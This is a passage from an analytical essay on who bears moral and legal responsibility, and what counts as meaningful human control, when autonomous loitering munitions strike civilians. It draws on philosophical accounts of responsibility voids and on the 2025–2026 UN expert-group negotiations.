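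A commander who merely follows a warning may not understand the weapon. If hay balers with tall loading arms appear in the square, the commander cannot tell from the warning about tractors whether the munition will attack them too, and would have to find somebody who knows. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of collective understanding, which requires that a group's members have complementary understanding and can also find and combine the relevant expertise, examine disagreements, and maintain this ability as the evidence or the membership changes. A repository that contains the answer is not enough. By this standard, a test centre that files its results and then loses the staff who could interpret them may no longer understand the weapon, even if it keeps every document.

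### What pooling would require

To satisfy a relaxed tracing condition, a team would need a way for members with partial understanding to communicate, a duty to pass information on, and someone able to act on the combined information.

The channel has to reach the person who decides, let that person send questions back, and carry honest information. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) defines distributed knowledge in terms of members who share everything they know, truthfully and without strategy. Armed forces and their suppliers cannot take such sharing for granted. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to play down a weakness, and a commander has a good military reason not to tell a civilian test team which valley the munition will search.

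Logic and law offer a model for the duty. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) holds a person or group to blame for an outcome if it happened and their combined knowledge included a way to prevent it. By this definition, a driver who could have avoided a runaway truck by accelerating, but had no means of knowing whether to accelerate or brake, is not to blame. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) extends this to cases where one group knew how another could have prevented the harm.

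Their example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. The killer had told a university psychiatrist about his plan. On their analysis, the university could estimate when the danger would be greatest, so it knew when her parents should take her away, but her parents did not know this. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in such a position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning.

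Under the definition, the commander alone is to blame for any farmer the munition kills, because every commander knows that never launching is a sure way to avoid such deaths. That result is unhelpful, and a more instructive question is who knew how to avoid the *wrong decision*, meaning launching when it is wrong or refusing when launching is fine. The commander did not know, because the right decision depended on the software. The test director did not know either, because it also depended on the season, so they could work out the right decision only by combining what they knew.

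The test director therefore differs from the university, which knew what the parents needed to do. A duty to warn that applies only to people with such knowledge would leave the test director free to say nothing. Testers need a broader duty to report every known weakness to anyone who may use the weapon, whether or not it seems to matter for the next mission, and commanders need a duty to ask about weaknesses. If the testers report 400 weaknesses, the commander may well overlook the one about tractors, so somebody has to compare the list with the place and season before each launch.

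Finally, the team's pooled knowledge has to reach someone who can use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need if safety depends on their intervention: enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. If the warning about tractors takes 30 minutes to get from the test centre to the operator, and the munition finds a tractor after 20, the operator receives the warning too late to intervene.

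However much people know, they still need to settle who will act. If the warning reaches both the commander and the operator in time, everyone who could stop the attack knows that it is wrong. But the operator may wait for an order to abort while the commander assumes that the operator has already aborted.

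## Whether partial responsibility adds up

Suppose that happens, and the munition kills a farmer on a tractor. If the operator and the commander both have a good excuse, nobody is responsible for the death, although either could have prevented it.

In *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands*, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their colleagues also specify that a problem of many hands exists only if the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for the outcome but no individual can. This excludes pure accidents. If lightning damages the munition's guidance and nobody could have foreseen it, neither the army nor any individual is responsible.

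According to *Uncovering the gap* (2025), the responsibility gap that people associate with AI reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be agents. If so, a theory of responsibility developed for committees should also help us understand responsibility for autonomous weapons.

### Three reviewers, when two would have been enough

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, offer such a theory. They speak of a responsibility void when several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

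- Agency: The person can act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong.
- Causal relevance: What the person did contributed causally to the outcome.
- Opportunity to avoid: The person had a reasonable alternative that would have made it less likely that they contributed.

Causal relevance is harder to define than it looks. Suppose three reviewers decide whether the munition may enter service, and two approvals are enough. All three have read a test report showing that the software mistakes weather-radar trucks for military radars, and all three approve anyway. A year later, a munition destroys such a truck and kills the meteorologist inside.

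Each reviewer can truthfully say that the munition would have entered service without their vote. If a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, then none of the three votes caused the approval, even though the approval consisted entirely of those votes.

Braham and van Hees avoid this result with a test from legal theory. An act is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, all of which actually obtained. For the first reviewer, it works as follows:

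1. Find some things that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome. The approvals of reviewers 1 and 2 are such a set, because they bring the munition into service whatever reviewer 3 does.
2. Take reviewer 1's approval out of the set. Reviewer 2's approval is not enough alone.
3. So reviewer 1's approval was necessary for that set to be sufficient, and it counts as a cause.

The sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are all sufficient, and each reviewer belongs to two of them. To extend the test to the meteorologist's death, we add to each set the launch, the truck's presence, the software's mistake and the failure to abort. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give an example with the same structure. Three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger, though two could have lifted it, and it would be odd to tell any of them that they had not helped.

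The last condition concerns what else a reviewer could have done. In the 2009 paper, the measure is a strategy's "avoidance potential", which is the number of feasible combinations of other people's actions in which the strategy does not contribute to the outcome. The other two reviewers can vote in four ways:

| How the other two vote | Does an approving vote help cause the approval? | Does a rejecting vote help cause it? |
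|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Yes | No |
| Only the first approves | Yes | No |
| Only the second approves | Yes | No |
| Neither approves | No | No |

If all four are feasible, approving has an avoidance potential of 1 and rejecting has a potential of 4. Even if each reviewer is certain that the others will approve, so that only the top row is feasible, rejecting still scores 1 and approving 0. All three are therefore responsible, provided that rejecting the munition was a reasonable option. If someone had threatened to kill a reviewer who voted no, rejecting would not have been reasonable, and that reviewer would not be responsible. Similarly, a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it.

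A person can meet this condition even if they could not have prevented the outcome. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each firing a shot that would have killed on its own. Neither could have saved the victim by holding fire, but each could have avoided being a cause of the death, so both are responsible.

### Why the shares do not have to make a whole

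Each of the three reviewers can be fully responsible, rather than bearing a third of the responsibility. Braham and van Hees do not assign amounts, and they point out that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman has argued against treating responsibility as relative shares of a fixed sum. A good reason to agree with him is that approving a dangerous weapon after reading the test report is no less wrong when twenty-nine colleagues do the same, so each of thirty reviewers could also be fully responsible. If responsibility were a fixed sum, an army could reduce each reviewer's share to a thirtieth by appointing a panel of thirty.

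Small amounts of responsibility also don't have to add up to full responsibility. Suppose the report had mentioned the problem only in an obscure footnote. Each of the three reviewers might then be slightly at fault for not asking about it, but nobody would be fully responsible for the meteorologist's death.

Compensation differs from blame. If the reviewers owe the meteorologist's family €90,000, whatever one of them pays reduces what the others owe. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five meanings of responsibility: virtue, obligation, accountability, blameworthiness and liability. Of these, liability to pay comes closest to a sum that people can divide. Inferring from shared liability that blame must be shared in the same way confuses liability with blameworthiness.

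To find out whether partial responsibility adds up, we have to check whether each part of the harm that calls for a responsible person has one. We cannot find this out by totalling percentages.

### How everyone can have an excuse

Braham and van Hees describe several ways in which nobody may be responsible for an outcome, including failures of coordination. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to choose between Grand Central Station and a café. They choose differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had an option that made missing each other less likely.

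The operator and the commander who failed to save the farmer each had a better option, which was to abort. Aborting would have been right whatever the other person did, and two attempts to abort do no more harm than one. On this account, both are therefore responsible.

This changes if a faulty display falsely indicates to the commander that the operator has aborted, and to the operator that the commander has. Both then justifiably but wrongly believe that they have nothing left to do. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They once argued that such voids arise only in peculiar circumstances, but later accepted that this was not very convincing outside committees. They also recognise voids that depend on a moral rule. In a discursive dilemma, for example, the members of a committee could have blocked the decision only by voting against their honest beliefs, which leaves a void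 if one thinks they ought not to do that.

Epistemic voids are particularly important for autonomous weapons. The formal account assumes that people know which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions, and are uncertain only about what the others will do. The reviewers fit this assumption fairly well, since they had read about the weakness, but an engineer who never thought of weather radars does not. The account can explain why the engineer might be excused, but it can't settle whether the engineer should have thought of weather radars, which is usually what people disagree about.

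Its results also depend on whom we include in the analysis. If we look only at the panel's vote, a reviewer who voted against the munition is not responsible for the approval. If we include how the panel was formed, that reviewer may be responsible, for instance because the vote could not have taken place if they had refused to join. Braham and van Hees accept that we have to make and justify this choice before we start. For a weapon, it matters whether the analysis begins with the launch or with the engineer's choice of training images.

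Braham and van Hees also prove that organisations face a trade-off involving what they call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is choosing between Ben and Alice, who are both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks a tie by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

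The theorem applies to procedures with at least three possible outcomes. If such a procedure never produces a void and never fragments responsibility, it must have a dictator, someone who can bring about any outcome regardless of what the others do. Nobody has that power over the munition, since the commander cannot change what the software recognises and the engineer cannot order a launch. So the army's procedure must allow voids, fragmentation or both.

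Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation, and for weapons this seems right. If the engineer answers for the kind of vehicle the munition struck and the commander for its striking in a village, they can cover the harm between them even though each is responsible for a different feature of it. The theorem is also less alarming than it may sound, because it shows only that some combination of choices and beliefs would lead to a void or to fragmentation, not that this will happen in any actual attack, and because it counts every feature of an outcome, however trivial.

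### Who answers for a mistake that nobody predicted

In a harder version of the meteorologist's death, no report mentions weather radars, and nobody has thought of them. But everyone involved knows that software of this kind sometimes makes mistakes its makers did not expect.

Marcus Schulzke would distribute responsibility along the chain of command and among developers, according to how much each person's actions or omissions contributed. He thinks commanders would be about as responsible for autonomous weapons as they are now for soldiers, because they have similar powers to restrict what both may do. This approach keeps blame on individuals and fits the way armies already work.

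A commander who can restrict a weapon may still be unable to foresee what it will do. Under the usual doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for crimes by subordinates they effectively controlled if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander may have had no reason to expect the weapon's mistake, and technical information often loses detail on its way up the ranks. Measuring each person's contribution to a death does not establish fault, since someone can contribute a great deal without being at fault.

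In practice, the blame may also fall on whoever was closest. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a test car using Uber's self-driving technology killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but authorities dropped the criminal investigation into the company. According to the chapter, programmers of weapons can also be criminally responsible if they could foresee a risk and had a duty to address it. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case of the weather radars, because people will disagree about whether the programmers could have foreseen them.

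Niël Conradie instead attributes responsibility to the collective that includes the weapon, and then considers how to divide the resulting burdens among its members. Braham and van Hees, who consider only individual responsibility, agree that responsibility voids may disappear if groups can be responsible too.

A group that qualifies is hard to find. According to List and Pettit, a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence and controls which one it takes. A battalion may well meet these requirements, but a software company, a test centre, a ministry and a battalion together probably don't, because they have no common procedure for judging anything. Yet all four contributed to the mistake about the truck. And if a group's members did nothing wrong individually, they may reasonably ask why they should bear its burdens.

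Miller (2025) argues that responsibility can be collective without a collective that bears it. On this account, people act jointly if each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others have it too. Each is then individually responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies close-up images and confirms it, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. All of them are morally responsible for killing the man, though the army's rules may make only the commander officially answerable.

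This fits well with the point that responsibility is not a fixed sum, but its reliance on a shared aim is a weakness. The drone crew shared the aim of killing the man only if he was laying a bomb. An engineer who sorted images of vehicles three years before the war may not have shared any aim with the commander who launched the munition, and neither of them aimed to kill a meteorologist.

Miller's better argument, which does not require a joint action, is that politicians and commanders are responsible for the bad results if they used a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In an April policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) writes that "there is not a moral responsibility gap" in such cases.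 The article, published in October, adds "arguably" to this claim.

People who know a mistake is possible are responsible if they take an unreasonable risk, but every weapon carries some risk. If the commander had good evidence that mistakes were very rare, and had kept the munition away from towns, it is not clear that the commander is to blame for the truck. Miller also suggests that armies can create responsibilities by redesigning roles, for instance by making an officer responsible for checking each software update. This seems more promising than looking for someone to blame afterwards, because the officer knows about the duty in advance.

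*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) treats responsibility as a political question about institutions rather than a single kind of responsibility that everyone must either have or lack. It gives three reasons. Expecting individuals to follow every step of a fast machine's work would burden them unfairly. Institutions and their technology also shape what soldiers can see and do. And some values, such as civilians' assurance that soldiers will not abuse their power, depend on institutions rather than on any one soldier's good character.

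On this view, institutions should separate the different ways of holding people to account and use each where it is fair and effective. The manufacturer might pay damages, the commander might lose a promotion, and others might face criminal charges or public disapproval. To decide what is fair, we should apply the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and imagine choosing the rules without knowing whether we will be a politician, a company executive or a young lieutenant who has to decide whether to use the weapon. Nobody choosing this way would agree to rules that put all the blame on lieutenants or excused them completely.

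The proposal covers people whom the other accounts easily miss, such as defence consultants, whose computer simulations influence which weapons soldiers receive. The paper reports that some of these simulations contain no civilians. But a fair system of penalties is not the same as responsibility for a death. A manufacturer can pay damages without having done anything wrong, as companies often do under strict product liability, so the payment would not tell the meteorologist's family who wronged him. The proposal may well be the best way to allocate costs and incentives, but it settles the question of blame only for those who accept its definition of responsibility.

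Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard insist on the personal side of responsibility, which the political conception sets aside. For them, responsibility must be justified and fair, and the individual must accept the resulting praise or blame as a judgement of their own character. Nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon may do, so people who design, develop or use one must make what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit, in which they voluntarily accept responsibility beforehand for whatever happens.

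They think this gambit is permissible only for non-lethal autonomous weapons, since with lethal ones people would be gambling with the lives of others. Whether a weapon is non-lethal depends on its purpose, so one intended to destroy equipment can count. But they also want the risk of killing anyone to be as low as possible, which would exclude attacks on radar vehicles with crews inside.

Accepting responsibility seems to be the wrong test, however. Drunk drivers are responsible for the accidents they cause even if they refuse to accept it. And if an officer sincerely accepts blame for something nobody could have foreseen, we may admire the officer without thinking the blame is deserved. Willingness to answer for a weapon may make people more careful, which is a good reason to ask for it in advance, but it cannot make them culpable for a blameless mistake.

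Of these views, Miller's point about knowingly taking risks is the most helpful for explaining who is to blame for the meteorologist's death, and the political conception is the most helpful for explaining who should bear the resulting losses. Neither guarantees that someone will be fully to blame whenever the munition kills the wrong person.

### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think we should not expect someone to be to blame for every harm that an autonomous machine causes. They argue that some of these harms are blameless and that designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest, so there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, the real problem is control gaps, which occur when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

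Their claim about responsibility is easier to accept when nobody could have done better, because then it seems right that nobody is to blame. But if three reviewers were each slightly careless about a footnote and a man died, many people will feel that the blame is too small for the harm. One can insist that slight blame is all that anyone deserves, and that grave harm does not always call for grave blame, but those who disagree will still see a gap.

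Whichever side is right, it is useful to separate the two questions. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective, and proposes to replace it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The munition can combine responsibility and control in four ways:

| | Acceptable risk | Control gap |
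|---|---|---|
| **Someone on the attacking side is responsible** | A commander deliberately aims a reliable munition at a civilian truck | Three reviewers approve a munition that they know mistakes civilian trucks for radars |
| **Nobody on the attacking side is responsible** | A boy has hidden in a genuine enemy radar vehicle, and nobody could have known | Careful tests have missed a fault that makes the munition strike one civilian vehicle in five |

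In the top left case, "acceptable risk" describes the munition and not the commander's use of it. The top right case shows that everyone in a group can be fully responsible without the group having meaningful control. The reviewers are responsible because they released a weapon that others could not adequately control, and they are no less to blame if the enemy then jams the abort link and the commander can only watch. The two snipers are a simpler example, since each is responsible for a death that neither could have prevented alone. So an army would be wrong to argue that its weapon must be under control because it can name ten people who will answer for it.

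Conversely, the fact that nobody is to blame for a death does not show that nobody had meaningful control. Nobody is to blame for the boy's death, but the commander may have chosen the target, understood the munition and been able to stop it until the last second. Similarly, a surgeon does not lack control of an operation because the patient has an undetectable allergy. The tracing condition is consistent with this, since it does not require someone to be at fault for every death.

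The absence of a responsible person can still be evidence of poor control, depending on why each person is excused. Control may have been good if nobody could have known what would happen. But an excuse such as "I thought the operator had already aborted" suggests a fault in the arrangements, even if the belief was reasonable, because other people in the same posts will probably make the same mistake in the next attack.

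A control gap also exists before anyone gets hurt, whereas no one can be blamed for a death until it happens. If further tests show that the munition strikes one civilian vehicle in five, the army can withdraw it without first agreeing on who would have been to blame.

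## Whether a human contribution at the time of attack can be replaced

Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that each attack needs a human decision shortly before it happens, and that good work by engineers, testers and planners cannot replace that decision. Few people doubt that earlier decisions can also matter a great deal. An army that withdraws a faulty munition, for example, prevents every mistaken strike the munition would have carried out, perhaps months in advance.

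Peter Asaro's demand for a "near-time decision" is one version of this view. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, argued in 2014 that both law and ethics require humans to make lethal decisions in near time. Article 36 objects to pressing a button without awareness, which concerns the quality of the decision as well as its timing. A munition that may strike 59 minutes after launch seems to fail all of these tests. But the critics object on several grounds, and people who act early can answer some of these objections better than others.

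### Facts that change after launch

The simplest argument that a human contribution at the time of attack cannot be replaced is that earlier information becomes outdated. Suppose civilian vehicles drive up to a roadside radar at random, once every two hours on average. The probability that at least one has arrived t hours after the last check is 1 − e^(−t/2). For a radar on a remote hill, where a vehicle comes once a month on average, this probability grows far more slowly.

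| Radar | Time from last check to strike | Probability that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 60 minutes | 39 percent |
| Roadside | 5 minutes | 4 percent |
| Roadside | 30 seconds | 0.4 percent |
| Remote hill | 60 minutes | 0.1 percent |

These numbers are invented, but they show that an hour-old decision about the hill can be safer than a 30-second-old decision about the roadside. If changing facts are the only concern, deciding late is only one way to act on good information. A commander can instead shorten the search, close the road or choose the hill.

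Such limits only deal with changes that somebody expected. A person who is still watching can also respond to a surrender, or to refugees on a road that was supposed to be closed. The case for a late decision is therefore strongest where events are hardest to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point about fighting in cities, where knowing a weapon's rules of behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do. They are also concerned about the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without human intervention. After nine hours, the probability for the roadside radar would be 99 percent.

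### Legal judgement about an actual target

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and this duty can arise only once an attack is under way.

Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. The people who prepare the loitering munition can do much of this beforehand, such as establishing that mobile radars are lawful targets and measuring how well the software recognises them. But nobody can say before launch which vehicle the munition will hit. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object, so people cannot fully meet it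 when they activate the weapon.

This has an awkward consequence when combined with the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, under which the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines":

1. Only people and their organisations have the duty to verify the target.
2. The duty lasts until somebody or something has identified the actual target.
3. The munition identifies its target after launch.
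4. So people still have this duty after launch, when they may have no contact with the munition.

People can fulfil a duty through a device, as when someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants sets a timer. A duty to control an attack therefore does not necessarily require someone to watch the munition, but the device has to be capable of the task. Software may recognise a radar well enough, but deciding whether the expected harm to a nearby family is excessive requires judging how much the radar matters.

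A commander can sometimes make that judgement in advance by considering the worst case. If the most harmful strike possible in the square would be proportionate, every other strike there would be too. This works on thinly populated land, but it rules out squares in which most strikes would have been lawful. In a town, the worst case will usually be unacceptable. The military advantage can also shrink after launch. Once a ceasefire begins, destroying a radar may achieve nothing, so even slight harm to civilians would be excessive.

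Asaro would not be satisfied with a worst-case judgement, because he regards applying the law as an essentially human activity in which someone has to interpret the rules for the case at hand. A defender of early decisions can reply that the commander did interpret the rules, but for a range of cases. They disagree about whether judging a range of possible attacks counts as judging the one that happens, and better sensors or tighter limits cannot settle that.

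### The person who is killed

Asaro also argues that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to take life in that case. This objection does not depend on mistakes. If the munition correctly identifies an enemy radar and kills the three soldiers inside, the attack may still wrong them, in Asaro's view, because nobody decided that they should die.

If Asaro is right, no limit on area or time can make up for the missing human decision. Yet ordinary warfare often lacks such a decision too. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and the F-16 pilot Ekelhof describes bombed a compound hidden by cloud without considering each person there. Asaro's supporters can reply that a person still chose the trench and the compound.

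This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on whether a human chose the particular target, rather than on how close to the attack they chose it. A commander who studies three particular radars the day before and orders an attack on them has considered the people inside more seriously than an operator who has two seconds to approve a symbol on a screen. Concern for the person killed is therefore a reason against letting software choose targets within a category, but a much weaker reason to require that the decision be made close to the time of attack.

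States have made a similar distinction. On 4 September 2026, the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in the new characterisation of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, it refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not to a class of targets within which the system chooses. The three radars would therefore be a specific group, while "any mobile radar in the square" would be a class.

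The ICRC (2026) proposes another distinction, between people and objects. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. This addresses part of Asaro's concern, though an attack on the radar vehicle would still kill the soldiers inside.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that fast systems which present the world as data shape how their users think and leave them little room to act as moral agents. If so, an operator may approve an attack just before it happens and still not make the kind of moral decision that Asaro wants. Schwarz doubts that humans can have meaningful control of autonomous weapons at all, though one could also take her argument as a reason to do the thinking earlier, away from the screen.

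### Three roles, and who can fill them

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for humans from concerns like these. A human should be:

- a fail-safe, who helps to prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm
- an "accountability attractor", whom the law can hold responsible if the weapon violates it
- a moral agent, who ensures that a human and not a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property

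People who act early can fill part of the first role, for example by engineering the munition to destroy itself if it leaves its square. But they can only prepare for malfunctions they have thought of. Someone present at the attack, with a clear picture and enough time, might notice one that nobody predicted. Humans can also cause errors. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, suggested that machines might one day comply with the law better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, though he did not assume that engineers would succeed.

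People who contribute before the attack can more easily fill the second role, being accountable for the outcome. The three reviewers who approved a munition despite knowing its weakness are responsible for the resulting death, however long before the attack they voted. A person present at the attack may even be a bad candidate, because an army can make a scapegoat of an operator who had no real chance to intervene. A live operator can make accountability easier to prove, but so can records and clear orders.

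Early contributors can fill the third role only if their decisions are specific enough. A commander who picks three radars is deciding about their crews, but an engineer who selects training images or a ministry that buys a thousand munitions is not deciding about anyone in particular. Adding more people like the engineer would not fill the role, because many decisions about categories do not add up to a decision about a particular person.

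Amoroso and Tamburrini use these roles to argue against both a single standard for all weapons and complete freedom for states to choose. They want the default to be a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets. States could lower that level for particular weapons and uses only by international agreement, and only if all three roles would still be filled. They consider systems that defend against incoming projectiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, less problematic than the Harpy.

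Placing the burden of proof on those who want less control is sensible when nobody knows how a weapon will behave. But requiring an international agreement for every exception could do harm. For example, one state could block an exception for an anti-missile system that protects civilians and worries nobody else.

### Wood's extensions of the will

Wood (2026) more directly rejects the demand that a human be involved during the attack. He defends "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or override after deployment. He argues that requiring oversight during the attack is a disguised ban, because it makes any fully autonomous use of a weapon impermissible by definition. He thinks people can still control such a weapon if they set its parameters, restrict where and how they deploy it, and link each deployment to a specific human decision.

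Wood distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will and systems onto which a person offloads it. Suppose one commander wants a particular air-defence battery destroyed and sends the loitering munition to a square that contains nothing else it could strike. The munition carries out what the commander has decided. Another commander tells a more sophisticated weapon to deal with whatever threatens the advance. This commander lets the software determine what counts as a threat, and so seems to have handed over the decision itself.

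The distinction explains why autonomy alone is not the problem. Wood now imagines his office thermostat as a smart device that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room's temperature in ways he cannot follow. He says it would remain under his control all day even if he could change its settings only early in the morning.

But the morning example also illustrates a critic's objection. If Wood learns at noon that his sick colleague is coming, the thermostat still carries out what he wanted in the morning, but he can't make it do what he wants now. Similarly, a munition without an abort link carries out what the commander wanted at launch, even if the commander now wants to stop it. Wood can fairly say that the commander controlled the launch and is answerable for having given up the power to intervene, but whether that amounts to control of the attack is still in dispute.

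The answer probably depends on how much the commander's reasons are likely to change. With bullets and shells, people lose the power to intervene for only seconds, so the loss hardly matters, but with the Harpy they may lose it for most of a day. Wood's argument is convincing for short flights and for places where no likely news would change the commander's mind, but weaker for long searches. It also assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith. Wood defends this by saying that people who act in bad faith would ignore any rule, but some well-meaning soldiers also stretch a limit when it gets in their way.

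### Instructions for a later time

Kate Devitt's "advance control directives" would make early decisions more formal. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients state how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Some military operations are too fast for human thought, and others are too slow for anyone to stay attentive throughout. Commanders would therefore deliberate beforehand and record what they authorise a system to do in specified circumstances. Devitt calls the result "meaningful human command", and work on this idea continued in 2026. Under this approach, human authority lies in the orders that govern a mission, much as a general can command troops without directing each of their movements.

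A directive of this kind has two advantages over a collection of settings. It gives somebody time to think about difficult cases, such as the radar beside a farmhouse, before they arise. It also shows who authorised what, so the engineer and the commander are less likely to each assume that the other has dealt with weather radars.

The medical comparison is less reassuring than it looks, though, because commanders, unlike patients, make decisions about other people's bodies. A doctor is also at the bedside when a patient's directive takes effect, and can consider whether the patient had this situation in mind. The directive can therefore still guide a sensible doctor even when it applies to a new drug that nobody foresaw. No one can make that judgement for the munition unless an operator can see what is happening and intervene. The comparison with command has the same weakness, since a general's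 troops can recognise that an order no longer makes sense.

An advance directive can therefore replace a live human in the situations it covers, if the software can recognise them. In all other cases, it can at best make the weapon hold fire. That would be a good default for a weapon that hunts radars, but less so for a ship's defences against missiles.

### Errors that no single step contains

Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2025 that errors arise in linked human and machine steps. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, which tend to treat human and machine decisions as separate, with one able to correct the other.

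Suppose the software labels the meteorologist's truck as a military radar, and an operator who sees the label approves the strike. The engineer's choice of training images produced the label, and the label shaped how the operator saw the truck, so the operator's decision still depended on the earlier steps. Calling the strike simply a machine error or simply an operator error would therefore be misleading.

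Decisions at the beginning can depend on a machine's output as much as the operator's later approval does. A commander may limit an attack to an empty square because a map shows no civilian traffic there, but software may have produced that map from old drone footage. A late human decision, like any other check, therefore needs information from outside the chain, such as a call from a patrol.

### What the December draft asked of states

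States have been arguing over similar questions in Geneva. Their experts dropped the word "meaningful" in favour of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks some states had come to see "meaningful" as too politicised. *Hankyoreh 21's ‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나 (2026)* reports that Pakistan explained the difference between judgement and control in September 2025. Judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack, and it includes setting the area, the duration and the type of target.

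Several provisions of the expert group's December 2025 draft favoured distributed control. Under the draft, states should ensure judgement and control "across the lifecycle", test weapons realistically, train those who use them and review important modifications. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

Two other provisions limited what early contributors could achieve alone. One called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly in view of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The other called for weapons whose effects "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control. An engineer's knowledge would not satisfy this second provision unless it reached the people who use the weapon. But neither provision specified when the assessing or anticipating must happen, so a commander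 could do both before launch.

### What changed by September 2026

The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of a session from 31 August to 4 September. At the start of that week's debate, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to accept the draft unchanged or strengthen it, and especially to keep the paragraph on the human role. The final report kept a requirement of human involvement but dropped many of the details. The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as participants and observers describe it.

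| December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict | Restrictions on such weapons remain |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Gone |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Gone |
| Human judgement and control needed for compliance with international law | Remains as "control and human judgement", with a narrower reference to law |
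| Due regard for ethical considerations | Gone |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Gone |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Gone, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Legal review of new weapons | Remains, within each state's existing obligations |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Gone |
| Measures that apply from design to use | References to design and development gone, but risk measures for various stages remain |
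| Capabilities and limitations that people understand | Use and anticipated effects that people *can* understand |

The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit matters most for distributed control. It had long been in the text, and Austria said that no delegation had previously objected to it and that it fully reflected existing law. Hankyoreh 21 reports that in the final week the United States called the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, not foresight of the weapon's own effects.

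These objections contradict each other. The United States and Austria both believed the ban merely repeated the law, in which case deleting it changed nothing, while Israel believed it would have added a new condition. States could therefore agree to remove the ban without agreeing on how the law applies to a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do.

The prohibition on manufacture and transfer was dropped earlier. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the Chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

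He also changed a provision on understanding, arguing that understanding is difficult to ensure. States would now have to ensure only that it is possible. A commander who has a test report but has not read it could meet this requirement, just as such a commander meets a loose reading of the tracing condition.

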